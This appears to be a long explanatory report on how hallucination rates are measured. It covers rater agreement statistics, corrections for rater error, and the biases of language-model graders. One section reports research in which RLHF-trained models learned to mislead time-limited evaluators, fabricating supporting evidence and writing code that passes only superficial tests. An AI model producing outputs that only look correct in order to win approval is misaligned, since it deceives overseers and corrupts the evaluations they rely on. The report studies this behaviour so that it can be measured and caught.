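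Liao and Sundar also varied whether participants were warned about possible errors or could check the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Two other groups had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, and clicking it was optional for one group and compulsory for the other. A fourth group had neither the icon nor the button. When checking was optional, nearly half the participants did it. The warning icon alone did not change trust in the AI, which fell only among people who clicked the button. The comparison is weaker where clicking was optional, because sceptical people may have been more likely to click.

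*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found a similar divide. People searching for information with a chatbot kept relying on wrong answers even though they had fact-checking tools. Some always checked the answers and others never did, and a warmer tone made people more likely to agree with an incorrect answer.

Raters differ from these users because checking is their job, but the results suggest that companies should do more than give raters a search box and tell them to be careful. Niwa and colleagues required raters to record a link and the relevant passage for their verdicts, which makes it much harder to pass a claim because it sounds right. This requirement matters more as models improve, because the remaining errors are harder to notice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) says that obvious hallucinations are easy to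 catch, while plausible citations and mostly correct summaries slip past users.

### Training on the errors that raters miss

A model trained on these verdicts may learn to make the kinds of error that raters don't notice. The 凤凰网 feature describes a similar worry in the industry in about 2025, that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become very good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be useful.

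Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, a model answers questions about a long passage and argues for its answer. In APPS, it writes a program to solve a problem. People had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each output was correct, and the researchers checked their verdicts against the known answers.

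Training made the models better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 points on APPS. Suppose a model gets 50 out of 100 answers wrong both before and after training. If the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept rises by 24 percentage points, they mark 12 more answers correct, and the model's published score rises by 12 points even though the model hasn't improved.

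On the reading task, the trained model picked out or invented evidence and built consistent arguments for false answers. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try but failed on other inputs. Nobody had asked the model to do this, but training also rewarded outputs that only looked right.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had time limits similar to those of some professional raters. GlobalLogic's workers reported having 10 or 15 minutes per task, and Bloomberg mentioned a three-minute limit. The professionals' job is harder in one respect, because the evaluators only had to decide whether an output was correct, while a professional may also have to compare two responses and judge their format, tone and safety in the same few minutes.

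Professional raters have other advantages over the raters in the study. Many can search the web, have written guidelines and know that someone may review their work. People who rate the same model for months may also learn how it tends to respond. The comparison with the study's raters fits a generalist working against a timer much better than a lawyer who spends several hours on one task. The models in the study were also small, and developers now often reward a model for passing thorough software tests or meeting a detailed rubric, so answers that merely look right are less likely to be rewarded. The increases of 24 and 18 points are therefore not a good estimate for current chatbots.

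The effect also depends on how a company uses the ratings. Google says its raters don't directly affect its models. If so, the errors they miss can't train Gemini to hide mistakes. The ChatGPT conversations that Cox wrote about, by contrast, were read to improve the models. A company that does this needs to know how many errors its raters miss, and it can find out by adding responses with known errors to their ordinary work. The results can also be used to correct a published error rate.

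## Measuring agreement between raters and correcting for their mistakes

A company can count its raters' mistakes only on responses whose faults it already knows. Many studies instead report how often two raters give the same response the same verdict, because this is easier to measure. Agreement shows whether raters apply the guidelines in the same way, but two raters can agree and still miss the same errors.

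### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two raters independently check the same 100 responses for false claims. Both flag 12 responses, both pass 70, and each flags 9 that the other passes. Percentage agreement, the share of responses on which their verdicts match, is 82%.

Some of those matches would happen by luck. Each rater flags 21 responses and passes 79. If they had chosen those 21 at random, both would flag a given response 4.4% of the time (0.21 × 0.21) and both would pass it 62.4% of the time (0.79 × 0.79), so they would agree on about 67% of responses without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, with this chance agreement, *P*ₑ:

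$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.82 - 0.668}{1 - 0.668} \approx 0.46$$

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. These two raters' agreement was a little less than halfway between chance and perfect.

The same 82% agreement can produce very different kappas. If two raters both flagged 41 of 100 responses, both passed 41, and each alone flagged nine of the other 18, kappa would be 0.64. If they both flagged 1 and both passed 81, with the same split on the other 18, it would be 0. Statisticians call high agreement with a low kappa the kappa paradox, but the zero is informative. In the second case, at least one rater flagged 19 responses and both flagged only one of those, so a flag from either rater is very weak evidence of a failure.

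Other coefficients handle rare labels differently. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), all three raters agreed on 84% of the items in one set, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.25. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when one label is much more common than the others, was 0.88. For the two raters above, AC1 would be 0.73 instead of 0.46. Readers therefore need to know which coefficient a study used, and preferably how many responses both raters flagged.

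Researchers often call a kappa "moderate" or "substantial", but James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that they don't all accept the same thresholds. James also recommends reporting a margin of error. With only 100 responses, the true value behind the kappa of 0.46 could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.7.

### Agreement in published studies

InstructGPT's training raters agreed 72.6% of the time when comparing responses. If they would agree 50% of the time by chance, that is a kappa of about 0.45. Ouyang and colleagues found slightly higher agreement, 77.3%, among a second group of raters who had not taken the screening test. In earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed about 73% of the time, so InstructGPT's contractors were about as consistent as those researchers.

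*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement between raters at three stages of building a set of rated responses. About 1,000 raters recruited through Scale AI scored the responses on five attributes. The researchers measured agreement with a quadratic weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for scores that are close together and penalizes a two-point gap four times as much as a one-point gap.

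| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The improvements included clearer rules for edge cases, such as whether coherence depends on earlier turns of a conversation. But the company also removed raters who often disagreed with others, and the researchers kept only the three most similar verdicts on each response. They then dropped about 10% of the samples because the helpfulness scores still differed too much. Choosing verdicts because they match raises kappa even if nobody's judgement improves, so 0.79 describes the finished dataset better than the raters. Nearly all the responses were coherent, which left little variation for raters to agree about and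 probably explains the low figure for coherence.

A clearer rubric can raise agreement without this kind of selection. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads a language model's internal activity and lists the instructions the model is working under. Two raters marked which of the listed instructions were hallucinated, and their kappa was 0.53, below the researchers' threshold of 0.70. The researchers then rewrote the rubric to separate unsupported additions from paraphrases, implied constraints and small differences in wording. On a new batch of 113 listed instructions, kappa was 0.75, though some of the rise may be due to chance because the batches differed.

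The PRISM rubric also defines hallucination narrowly. If a prompt sets a limit of 20 words and the system lists a limit of 50, raters record the wrong number under a separate score rather than as a hallucination, because the prompt does contain a word limit. A rule like this makes verdicts more consistent, but the hallucination rate then excludes errors most readers would expect it to include.

Agreement also varies when raters check facts. Amatya and colleagues had two people audit claim labels, who agreed on 78% to 84% of claims, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.64. In Niwa and colleagues' Japanese study, two additional raters relabelled 50 claims, and all the labels matched for 94% of them. However, these raters saw the passage behind the original verdict, so the study tested whether people read the same evidence in the same way, which is easier than finding the evidence independently.

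The same raters can be reliable on one question and unreliable on another, and averaging agreement across questions can hide the difference. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), two raters labelled 240 model-written texts about bushfires. They agreed every time on whether a text explicitly asserted that people had been arrested for arson, but only 52.5% of the time on whether it was responsive (kappa 0.12). The researchers therefore reported no results that depended on the responsiveness label.

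### Whether items, raters or the task cause disagreement

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tests whether raters disagree because some items are inherently ambiguous. Thirty-three graduate students judged pairs of responses to 720 prompts in two formats. They scored each response from 1 to 5 in one format, and in the other they picked the better response and recorded how much better it was. The same two students judged a given item in both formats, at different times and in a different order.

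Weighted kappa was 0.48 for separate scores and 0.43 for comparisons. This experiment therefore does not support the expectation that comparisons are more reliable, which often leads developers to prefer them.

The students strongly disagreed on about 10% of items in the scoring format and 13% in the comparison format, and these were mostly different items. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 would mean they were identical. Unrelated sets of those sizes would overlap by about 0.11, so the disagreement depended somewhat on the items themselves. A student's direct choice matched the one implied by their own scores only 60% of the time, although most mismatches involved a tie.

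Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in every setting, and that disagreement depends largely on the task format and the choice of raters. Their evidence about format is good, because the people and the items stayed the same. Their evidence about raters is weaker, because it compares the students with small language models rather than with other people. The students also had deliberately vague instructions to judge "quality", and raters with a detailed rubric might disagree about a more stable set of items.

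Much disagreement about preferences comes from differences in taste rather than mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined cases from two datasets, one of them HelpSteer2, in which raters preferred different responses. Length played a part in 38% of the cases in one dataset and 44% in the other, while errors and hallucinations played a part in only 14% and 24%. If one rater wants a 50-word answer about necklaces and another wants 350 words, a third rater can't determine who is right. More checking can settle a disagreement about a fact, such as whether Nora Tellwright joined Harrow Dye Works in 1943, because at least one of the raters is wrong or lacks evidence.

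### Raters who agree and are wrong

Raters agree more when they share a misunderstanding. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), the rubric had a label for abstentions, meaning responses that don't attempt an answer. Some prompts left out necessary details, and models replied by asking, for example, which team the user meant. Those replies should have counted as abstentions, but the raters mostly labelled them as incorrect. Both raters labelled 19 of these replies, and both got all 19 wrong. The researchers found the problem by checking the labels against the rubric, then relabelled 247 replies and replaced the figures they had already released.

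Raters can also miss the same evidence. If neither finds the history of the dye company, both will pass the wrong date in Tellwright's biography. Deadlines may have a similar effect, because hurried raters rely on the same superficial cues. James cites research suggesting that this can inflate agreement. In the extreme case, two raters who pass everything without reading it agree 100% of the time.

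A company needs two other measures to find out how often raters are right. Sensitivity is the share of bad responses that a rater flags, and specificity is the share of good responses that a rater passes. The company can estimate both by giving raters responses already known to be good or bad. If a rater flags 60 of 100 bad responses and passes 95 of 100 good ones, the rater's sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity is 0.95.

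### Correcting the flagged share

Once a company knows these two figures, it can estimate the true error rate from the share of responses that raters flagged. Let *p* be the true share of bad responses, *q* the flagged share, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Flags come from bad responses that raters catch and good responses that they wrongly flag, so

$$q = sp + (1-c)(1-p)$$

Solving for *p* gives

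$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If raters have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, flagging 27% of responses means that 40% are bad, and flagging 10.5% means that 10% are. The table shows what happens to 1,000 responses at each true rate.

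| | 40% are bad | 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses flagged | 240 of 400 | 60 of 100 |
| Good responses flagged | 30 of 600 | 45 of 900 |
| Flagged share | 27% | 10.5% |
| Share of flags that are false | 11% | 43% |

The 10.5% figure is close to the true rate only because the raters' mistakes nearly cancel out. They missed 40 bad responses and wrongly flagged 45 good ones. A developer who used the flagged responses to study the model's errors would find that over two-fifths of them contained no error.

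The share of responses these raters flag matches the true rate only when that rate is about 11%. At higher true rates, missed errors outnumber false flags and the flagged share is too low, while at lower rates it is too high. If only 2% of responses were bad, the raters would flag about 6%, three times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two-way bias in model graders, and the arithmetic is identical for people.

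The formula can also give impossible results, such as a true rate of −4% when raters flag 3% of responses. This happens because raters with a specificity of 0.95 should wrongly flag about 5% of responses even if the model made no mistakes. Either the sample was unusual or the estimate of specificity doesn't apply to these responses. The formula gives no result when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because raters are then as likely to flag a good response as a bad one.

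Sensitivity and specificity have to come from similar raters doing similar work. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) also advises estimating them separately for each group if they differ between groups. This matters when comparing two models. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones, so applying the same correction to both models would still favour the more assertive one.

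### The margin of error

A rate from a sample of responses is uncertain even if the raters are perfect. If raters flag 27% of 200 responses chosen at random, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 6 percentage points, so the flagged share could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 33%. Halving the margin would take four times as many responses.

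Correcting the rate widens the margin, because the formula divides by *s* + *c* − 1, which is 0.55 here. The estimates of sensitivity and specificity add uncertainty of their own. If they come from *m* bad and *r* good responses with known answers, and *n* is the number of responses in the main sample, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{m} + \frac{(1-p)^2 c(1-c)}{r}\right]$$

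The square root of this variance is the standard error. The next table gives 95% margins for a main sample of 200 responses.

| | 27% flagged | 10.5% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected rate | 27% ± 6 points | 10.5% ± 4 points |
| Corrected, if *s* and *c* are known exactly | 40% ± 11 points | 10% ± 8 points |
| Corrected, with *s* and *c* from 100 bad and 100 good responses | 40% ± 14 points | 10% ± 11 points |

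The corrected rate is less precise, but the uncorrected rate can have a narrow range that excludes the true rate. Here that range is 21% to 33%, and the true rate is 40%.

When errors are rare, testing raters on more good responses helps most, because small changes in specificity have a large effect on the corrected error rate. If raters flag 10.5% of responses, increasing the number of known good responses from 100 to 400 reduces the margin from about 11 points to 9, while adding 300 known bad ones instead barely changes it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the same advice for rare violations of a platform's rules.

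Correcting for errors with a small validation set can leave the estimate very imprecise. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, mainly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did not treat its corrected difference between two experimental conditions as a finding because the difference could have been anything from −15 to +20 points.

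Another method corrects the overall error rate without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. An expert rechecks a random sample of the responses that raters have already judged, and the company adjusts the raters' overall rate by the difference between the expert's and raters' rates in that sample. If raters flagged 27% of 1,000 responses, including 26 of the 100 rechecked, and the expert found errors in 38 of those 100, the adjusted rate would be 27% plus 12 percentage points, or 39%.

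Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method, called prediction-powered inference, gives a smaller margin of error than the Rogan-Gladen formula in large samples. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the rechecked responses aren't representative. It is therefore the better choice when an expert can recheck a random sample of the real work. The Rogan-Gladen formula is better when the known answers come from a separate set with a different share of bad responses.

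### Seeded items

Seeded items are responses with known answers that a company hides among a rater's ordinary tasks. They are the most direct way to measure sensitivity and specificity, and they show which raters need help. *DeepFact* (2026) made false claims by altering real sentences from AI-written research reports, introducing errors such as misattributed citations, misread evidence and overly general conclusions. The researchers checked every altered claim themselves, and a model and a person both checked the claims meant to be true. The seeds made up 25% of the items the experts judged.

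At that rate, a company pays for four verdicts to get three useful ones, and also pays to write the seeds. It can seed fewer items, but its estimates will take longer to become precise.

Seeds also need to be as hard to spot as real errors. Suppose raters catch 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the model's own. With 27% of responses flagged, the correction would give an error rate of 29% when the true rate is 40%. Plausible errors that models really made and an expert confirmed are better seeds than obvious, invented ones. The company also has to replace seeds regularly, because raters may recognise old ones or discuss them.

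### Several raters per item

Having three raters judge every response roughly triples the cost, and the benefit depends on how the company combines their verdicts. Suppose each rater has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Bad responses flagged | Good responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 60% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 65% | 1% |
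| At least one of three | 94% | 14% |

A majority vote removes most false flags but hardly helps with missed errors, because two raters still have to notice the same problem. Counting a response as bad when any rater flags it catches nearly all bad responses but produces many more false flags. Real raters will do worse than these figures, since they tend to overlook the same plausible errors.

A company can save money by adding raters only where the first ones disagree. Wang and colleagues started with three raters and added two more when the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, which averaged 3.41 raters per sample. This doesn't catch errors that all three raters missed. Their other quality checks were expensive, because at least two people reviewed every verdict and the project discarded about half of its annotations. Removing raters who often disagree with the others is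 risky, because a careful rater who finds errors that everyone else misses will also have low agreement.

### Adjudication and expert review

In adjudication, raters discuss their disagreements or another person decides between them. This costs less than rechecking everything because people review only the disputed items. In the Japanese fact-checking study, fixed rules settled 98% of the truthfulness labels, and two additional raters discussed the rest. The whole process still cost about $7.50 per claim, or more than $80 for an average response with 11 claims.

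For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two raters independently checked about 8,800 small units in the records of 20 research tasks completed by AI. Each full pass took 25 to 50 hours. The raters' kappa was 0.83 before they discussed and resolved every disagreement. Only this initial kappa measures reliability, because the later perfect agreement resulted from the discussion.

Adjudication tends to uncover errors that one rater missed. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled examples separately and then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels they changed, 69% became contradictions, which suggests that one expert had often overlooked a contradiction the other found. But adjudicators who review only disagreements won't see errors that both raters missed, so they should also check a random sample of the responses that everyone passed.

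Expert review helps most when ordinary raters can't follow the subject, but experts need time and sources too. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical professionals judged sections of chatbot answers and then saw comments about possible errors. In 12% of their decisions, they said they needed information beyond what they already knew. The comments often led them to mark an error, even in sections they hadn't thought needed research. The researchers chose sections with some sign of an error, so these rates would probably be lower for ordinary answers.

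Experts can concentrate on the responses that raters have flagged. If 10% of responses are bad and three raters each have the accuracy assumed above, about 22 in every 100 responses will get a flag from at least one rater. An expert reviewing those 22 would see about nine of the ten bad responses and could dismiss the false alarms. The company would pay for three ordinary checks of every response and an expert check of fewer than a quarter of them.

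## Using a language model as the grader

Checking claims by hand costs too much for the number of verdicts companies now need. At Niwa and colleagues' costs, fact-checking 1,000 average responses would cost more than $80,000, and a company may want to repeat the test for every new version of a model. Many error rates published since 2025 therefore come from model graders, with people checking only a sample of the verdicts. For example, in *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models for harmful social behaviour, such as flattering users or claiming to have feelings. Claude Opus 4.6 made 3,147 checks on each model, and the researchers used human labels to test the grader's reliability.

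### OpenAI's claim-grading procedure

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, includes the full prompts for one of its graders. That grader, an earlier OpenAI model called o3, used two steps to grade responses to prompts from two public tests, LongFact and FActScore.

In the first step, o3 lists the factual claims in a response that are relevant to the prompt. Each claim must be a single sentence that makes sense alone. It leaves out fiction and lists repeated claims once. In the second step, software divides the claims into batches of ten and gives each batch to a separate instance of o3, along with the original prompt and response. Each instance searches the web up to three times per claim, marks the claim true, false or unsure, and records links and passages as evidence. If the evidence contradicts the listed claim but not the original response,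 the mistake came from the first step and doesn't count as a factual error.

This is close to how a careful rater works, but OpenAI doesn't explain how "unsure" claims affect the published error rate. How a study counts such claims can matter a lot, as it did for the unverifiable claims in Niwa and colleagues' study.

OpenAI also graded responses to prompts that represent ordinary ChatGPT use, using a grader with web access that looked for major and minor errors. To validate the grader, people independently judged the claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. A review of the disagreements showed that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than people did. OpenAI used the grader's results to report that GPT-5 hallucinated less than its predecessors.

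The result is plausible, because people often miss errors when they lack time or knowledge. It also suggests that OpenAI shouldn't treat every disagreement as the grader's mistake. But a grader can find more errors than people do and still give the wrong error rate. Suppose a grader and a group of people judge 100 claims. Both flag 5 claims, the grader alone flags 20, the people alone flag 5, and both pass the other 70, so they agree on 75%. An inspector decides that the grader was right about 12 of its 20 claims and the people were right about 3 of their 5. If all the shared verdicts are correct, there are 20 errors, of which the grader found 17 and the people found 8. But 8 of the grader's 25 flags are false, and it puts the error rate at 25% when the true rate is 20%.

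OpenAI doesn't report the number of claims, how long people had to check them, or how often people agreed with each other. The last figure would help, since even 75% agreement may be close to how often people agree among themselves. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), people checking scientific claims agreed on only 72%. In OpenAI's validation, people judged only claims that the grader had extracted, so the validation couldn't show whether the grader had missed any. The system card doesn't describe a similar human check for the two-step procedure with o3.

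It also doesn't identify who judged the disagreements, or whether they knew which verdict came from the grader. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. The researchers compared existing human labels for news summaries with verdicts from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two of them then settled 141 disagreements. Both models disagreed with the original label in 84 of these, and the two researchers sided with the models in 70 of the 84.

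The original raters may have missed many errors. But the researchers saw each model's explanation and the passage it marked as false, while the human labels had no reasons attached. An explanation can reveal a real error, but it can also make a weak objection sound convincing. A fairer inspection would hide whether a human or a model gave each verdict, and show reasons for both or neither.

### Whether a claim is unsupported or untrue

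A grader can also give wrong verdicts because its prompt defines an error badly. Many hallucination tests supply a short reference answer for each question. Suppose the question is "Where was Nora Tellwright born?" and the reference answer is "Leeds". The response "Leeds, in 1921" is true, but the reference doesn't support the year. A grader told to flag unsupported claims will flag this response, even though it should pass if the prompt asks only whether the response is true.

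Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much this distinction matters. They gave three small models 300 questions from three public datasets, producing 900 question-answer pairs. One person labelled every response for truth, consulting other sources if the reference wasn't enough. A second person independently labelled 300 of the responses, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.81. The first person, whose labels served as the standard, labelled 45% of the responses as hallucinations.

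The researchers then used two prompts to ask seven model graders whether the reference supported the response and whether the response was factually correct. The table combines the results for all 900 responses. The figures in brackets are how many of the 499 good responses the grader wrongly flagged and how many of the 401 bad responses it missed.

| Grader | Flagged when asked about support | Flagged when asked about truth |
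|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% (381, 4) | 48% (76, 47) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% (84, 43) | 44% (54, 58) |
| GPT-5-mini | 71% (255, 15) | 44% (58, 66) |
| GPT-5-nano | 58% (172, 50) | 42% (65, 90) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% (181, 61) | 35% (51, 136) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% (278, 48) | 42% (95, 122) |
| Llama-3-8B | 57% (216, 108) | 19% (26, 260) |

Changing the prompt cut the hallucination rate GPT-5.4 reported for the same responses from 86% to 48%. Claude Opus 4.7 reported similar rates with both prompts, so choosing a strong model doesn't guarantee that it will interpret a vague prompt as intended. Llama-3-8B erred in the opposite direction, missing nearly two thirds of the bad responses when asked about truth.

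Valjakka and colleagues also tested whether the truth prompt worked better only because it was more detailed. With GPT-5-mini, adding structure to the support prompt made no detectable difference, and a short version of the truth prompt worked as well as the longer one, so the improvement came from how the prompt defined an error.

Three older automated methods did worse than the best model graders. ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a response shares with the reference, flagged 30% of responses and missed 195 bad ones. A model trained to decide whether one text follows from another flagged 96%. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, was wrong about 269 of the 900 responses. It flagged 47%, close to the 45% that human raters flagged, only because its 146 false flags nearly cancelled out its 123 missed errors.

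These results come from short reference answers and small, older models, and one person's judgments were the standard. Graders can do much better when the reference answer clearly determines whether a response is correct. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 400 short responses, including answers to mathematics problems. Its kappa was 0.97 with one human rater and 0.93 with another, and the two raters had a kappa of 0.95 with each other.

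Checking whether a document supports the response is still the right approach when the user has told the model to rely on that document. A company that wants to measure truth should say so in the grader's prompt and test the prompt on responses that people have labelled by the same definition.

### Checking rubrics for long tasks

Graders also have to check whether a response meets the criteria in a rubric. This is harder when the output is a long research report, or a record of everything a model did while working on a coding project. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 such checks, each pairing an output with one yes-or-no criterion. The research reports averaged about 7,000 tokens and the coding records about 49,000.

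Creating the correct answers took about 500 hours of human work, or roughly 12 minutes per check. Hired raters and a separate internal group labelled each check independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers settled the rest by reviewing the evidence again.

The researchers scored each grader by averaging the share of satisfied criteria that it passed and the share of unsatisfied criteria that it failed, so random guessing would score 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on research reports, with 94.7, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding, with 89.4. Human raters averaged 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding, measured against the final labels. The best models were about as accurate as people, even though the comparison slightly favours people because the final labels came from their verdicts. The researchers had removed about 6% of the original criteria for being ambiguous or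 impossible to verify, so graders may do worse on an unedited rubric.

Peng and colleagues found that two common mistakes were accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion and adding requirements that the rubric didn't contain. In one example, a hidden system prompt told an assistant never to reveal secrets and not to mention this rule. The assistant refused to reveal a password-like key, but explained the rule to the user. The grader had to judge whether the assistant had avoided disclosing the system prompt. It passed the response because the assistant had kept the key secret, which was a different requirement.

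Checking several criteria in one request is cheaper but can be less accurate. On coding records, every model tested lost accuracy when it checked four or five criteria at once, often by 10 points or more. The effect on research reports was small and mixed. OpenAI's grader, which checks claims in batches of ten, has a different task because it looks up each claim on the web, but the coding result is a good reason to test whether smaller batches would change its error rate.

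Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict also helped, but votes beyond the first three to five made little difference because a model repeats many of its mistakes.

### Length and order

Language models used as graders often prefer longer responses. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places, after the researchers accounted for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list. Some of this preference may be deserved, because a longer answer can be more complete, and completeness was one of the grading criteria.

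Other experiments tried to separate length from content. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three graders, including a Llama model, preferred responses that were longer but no better, while Claude preferred the shorter versions and GPT-4o had almost no preference. All of them preferred the longer response when the shorter one was incomplete. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in 21 graders on one common test, but cautions against assuming the same for other tasks. A company therefore needs to test its own grader, preferably by padding some responses with harmless text and checking whether the scores rise.

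The order of responses can matter even more. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed four older families of open-weight models the same pairs in both orders, and the winner changed 55% of the time. Stronger models are more consistent, but one of the better graders in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) still changed about 15% of its verdicts. Running every comparison in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie removes most of this bias, but requires twice as many gradings. Grading each response separately avoids the bias.

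### Confident tone

Using a model instead of people doesn't eliminate the preference for confident wording. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had models grade job interviews with identical technical content but different wording. Llama 70B credited 7 of 11 confident candidates with at least basic competence, but only 2 of 11 who hedged. The sample is small and the model is older.

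*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested several models by making one of two responses sound more assertive. With an ordinary prompt, the models became about 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to favour that response. One alternative prompting method reduced the effect almost to zero, and another increased it to between 8 and 14 points. The prompt can therefore limit this bias, but asking for more elaborate reasoning may not be enough.

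A grader with access to evidence can still be swayed by outside opinions. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a grader checked a database and confirmed that a model had moved all 200 rows correctly, but still marked the work as a failure after seeing a false assessment attributed to an expert. A company should therefore avoid showing a grader earlier verdicts, just as it should keep human raters from seeing each other's answers.

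### Preference for its own family's responses

A model may rank its own response first because that response is the best, so a fair test of self-preference has to compare how different graders rank the same response. Ansari and colleagues made this comparison for the medical answers in their study. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

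The graders weren't told who had written the answers. When the researchers revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions, so hiding a model's name does little to prevent the bias.

The preference can extend to related models. Awuni and colleagues never asked a model to grade its own responses, but graders from each of the four model families still gave models in their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than graders from other families gave those models. Familiarity may be one reason. Graders could predict text from their own family more easily, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity caused the preference.

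Language models can favour their own answers even when the grading criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tests in which code could determine the correct verdict. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass a failure of its own as one by an unrelated model. Such mistakes were rare, since it judged about 97% of criteria correctly overall. Most of the other graders also favoured themselves on these problems. On IFEval, self-preference was statistically clear for only two of the 12 graders. On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective criteria, it changed scores by up to 10 points.

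Other studies found little or no self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of it, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no effect in the model families it examined. The grading format probably explains part of the difference between studies. Pombal and colleagues found much more bias when graders chose between two responses than when they checked individual criteria. A grader's preferences can affect a ranking of eight good medical answers much more than a check of one answer against a reference.

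When Huang and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ranking of their 26 models hardly changed. This gives some confidence in comparisons between models, but two graders can produce the same ranking and very different error rates.

In OpenAI's public-test evaluation, o3 graded its own responses as well as GPT-5's. If o3 favoured its own responses, GPT-5's improvement would have looked smaller than it was. A general preference for OpenAI's models would matter more when comparing them with another company's models. The simplest precaution is to use graders from several companies. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among graders from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

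### Work that remains for human raters

People still need to decide what a good response is. Models can draft rubrics quickly, but Zhang and colleagues found that these drafts often leave out criteria that experts include. Even if a model writes the rubrics, human verdicts can show what is wrong with them.

For *MISHAP-Bench*, a hallucination test for models that process audio, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) had seven researchers label 1,000 responses, then compared the labels with a model grader's verdicts. They give the example of a question about the violin technique in a piano recording. A rubric might pass only responses that point out there is no violin, and so fail one that says it can't identify a violin technique. If people consider that response acceptable, the rubric needs to change. The team revised the rubrics and the grader's prompt after studying such disagreements, then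 used the grader to produce the published rates. Anyone who does this should set aside some labelled responses for a final test, because a prompt adjusted to fit 1,000 labels will usually agree with those labels better than with new ones.

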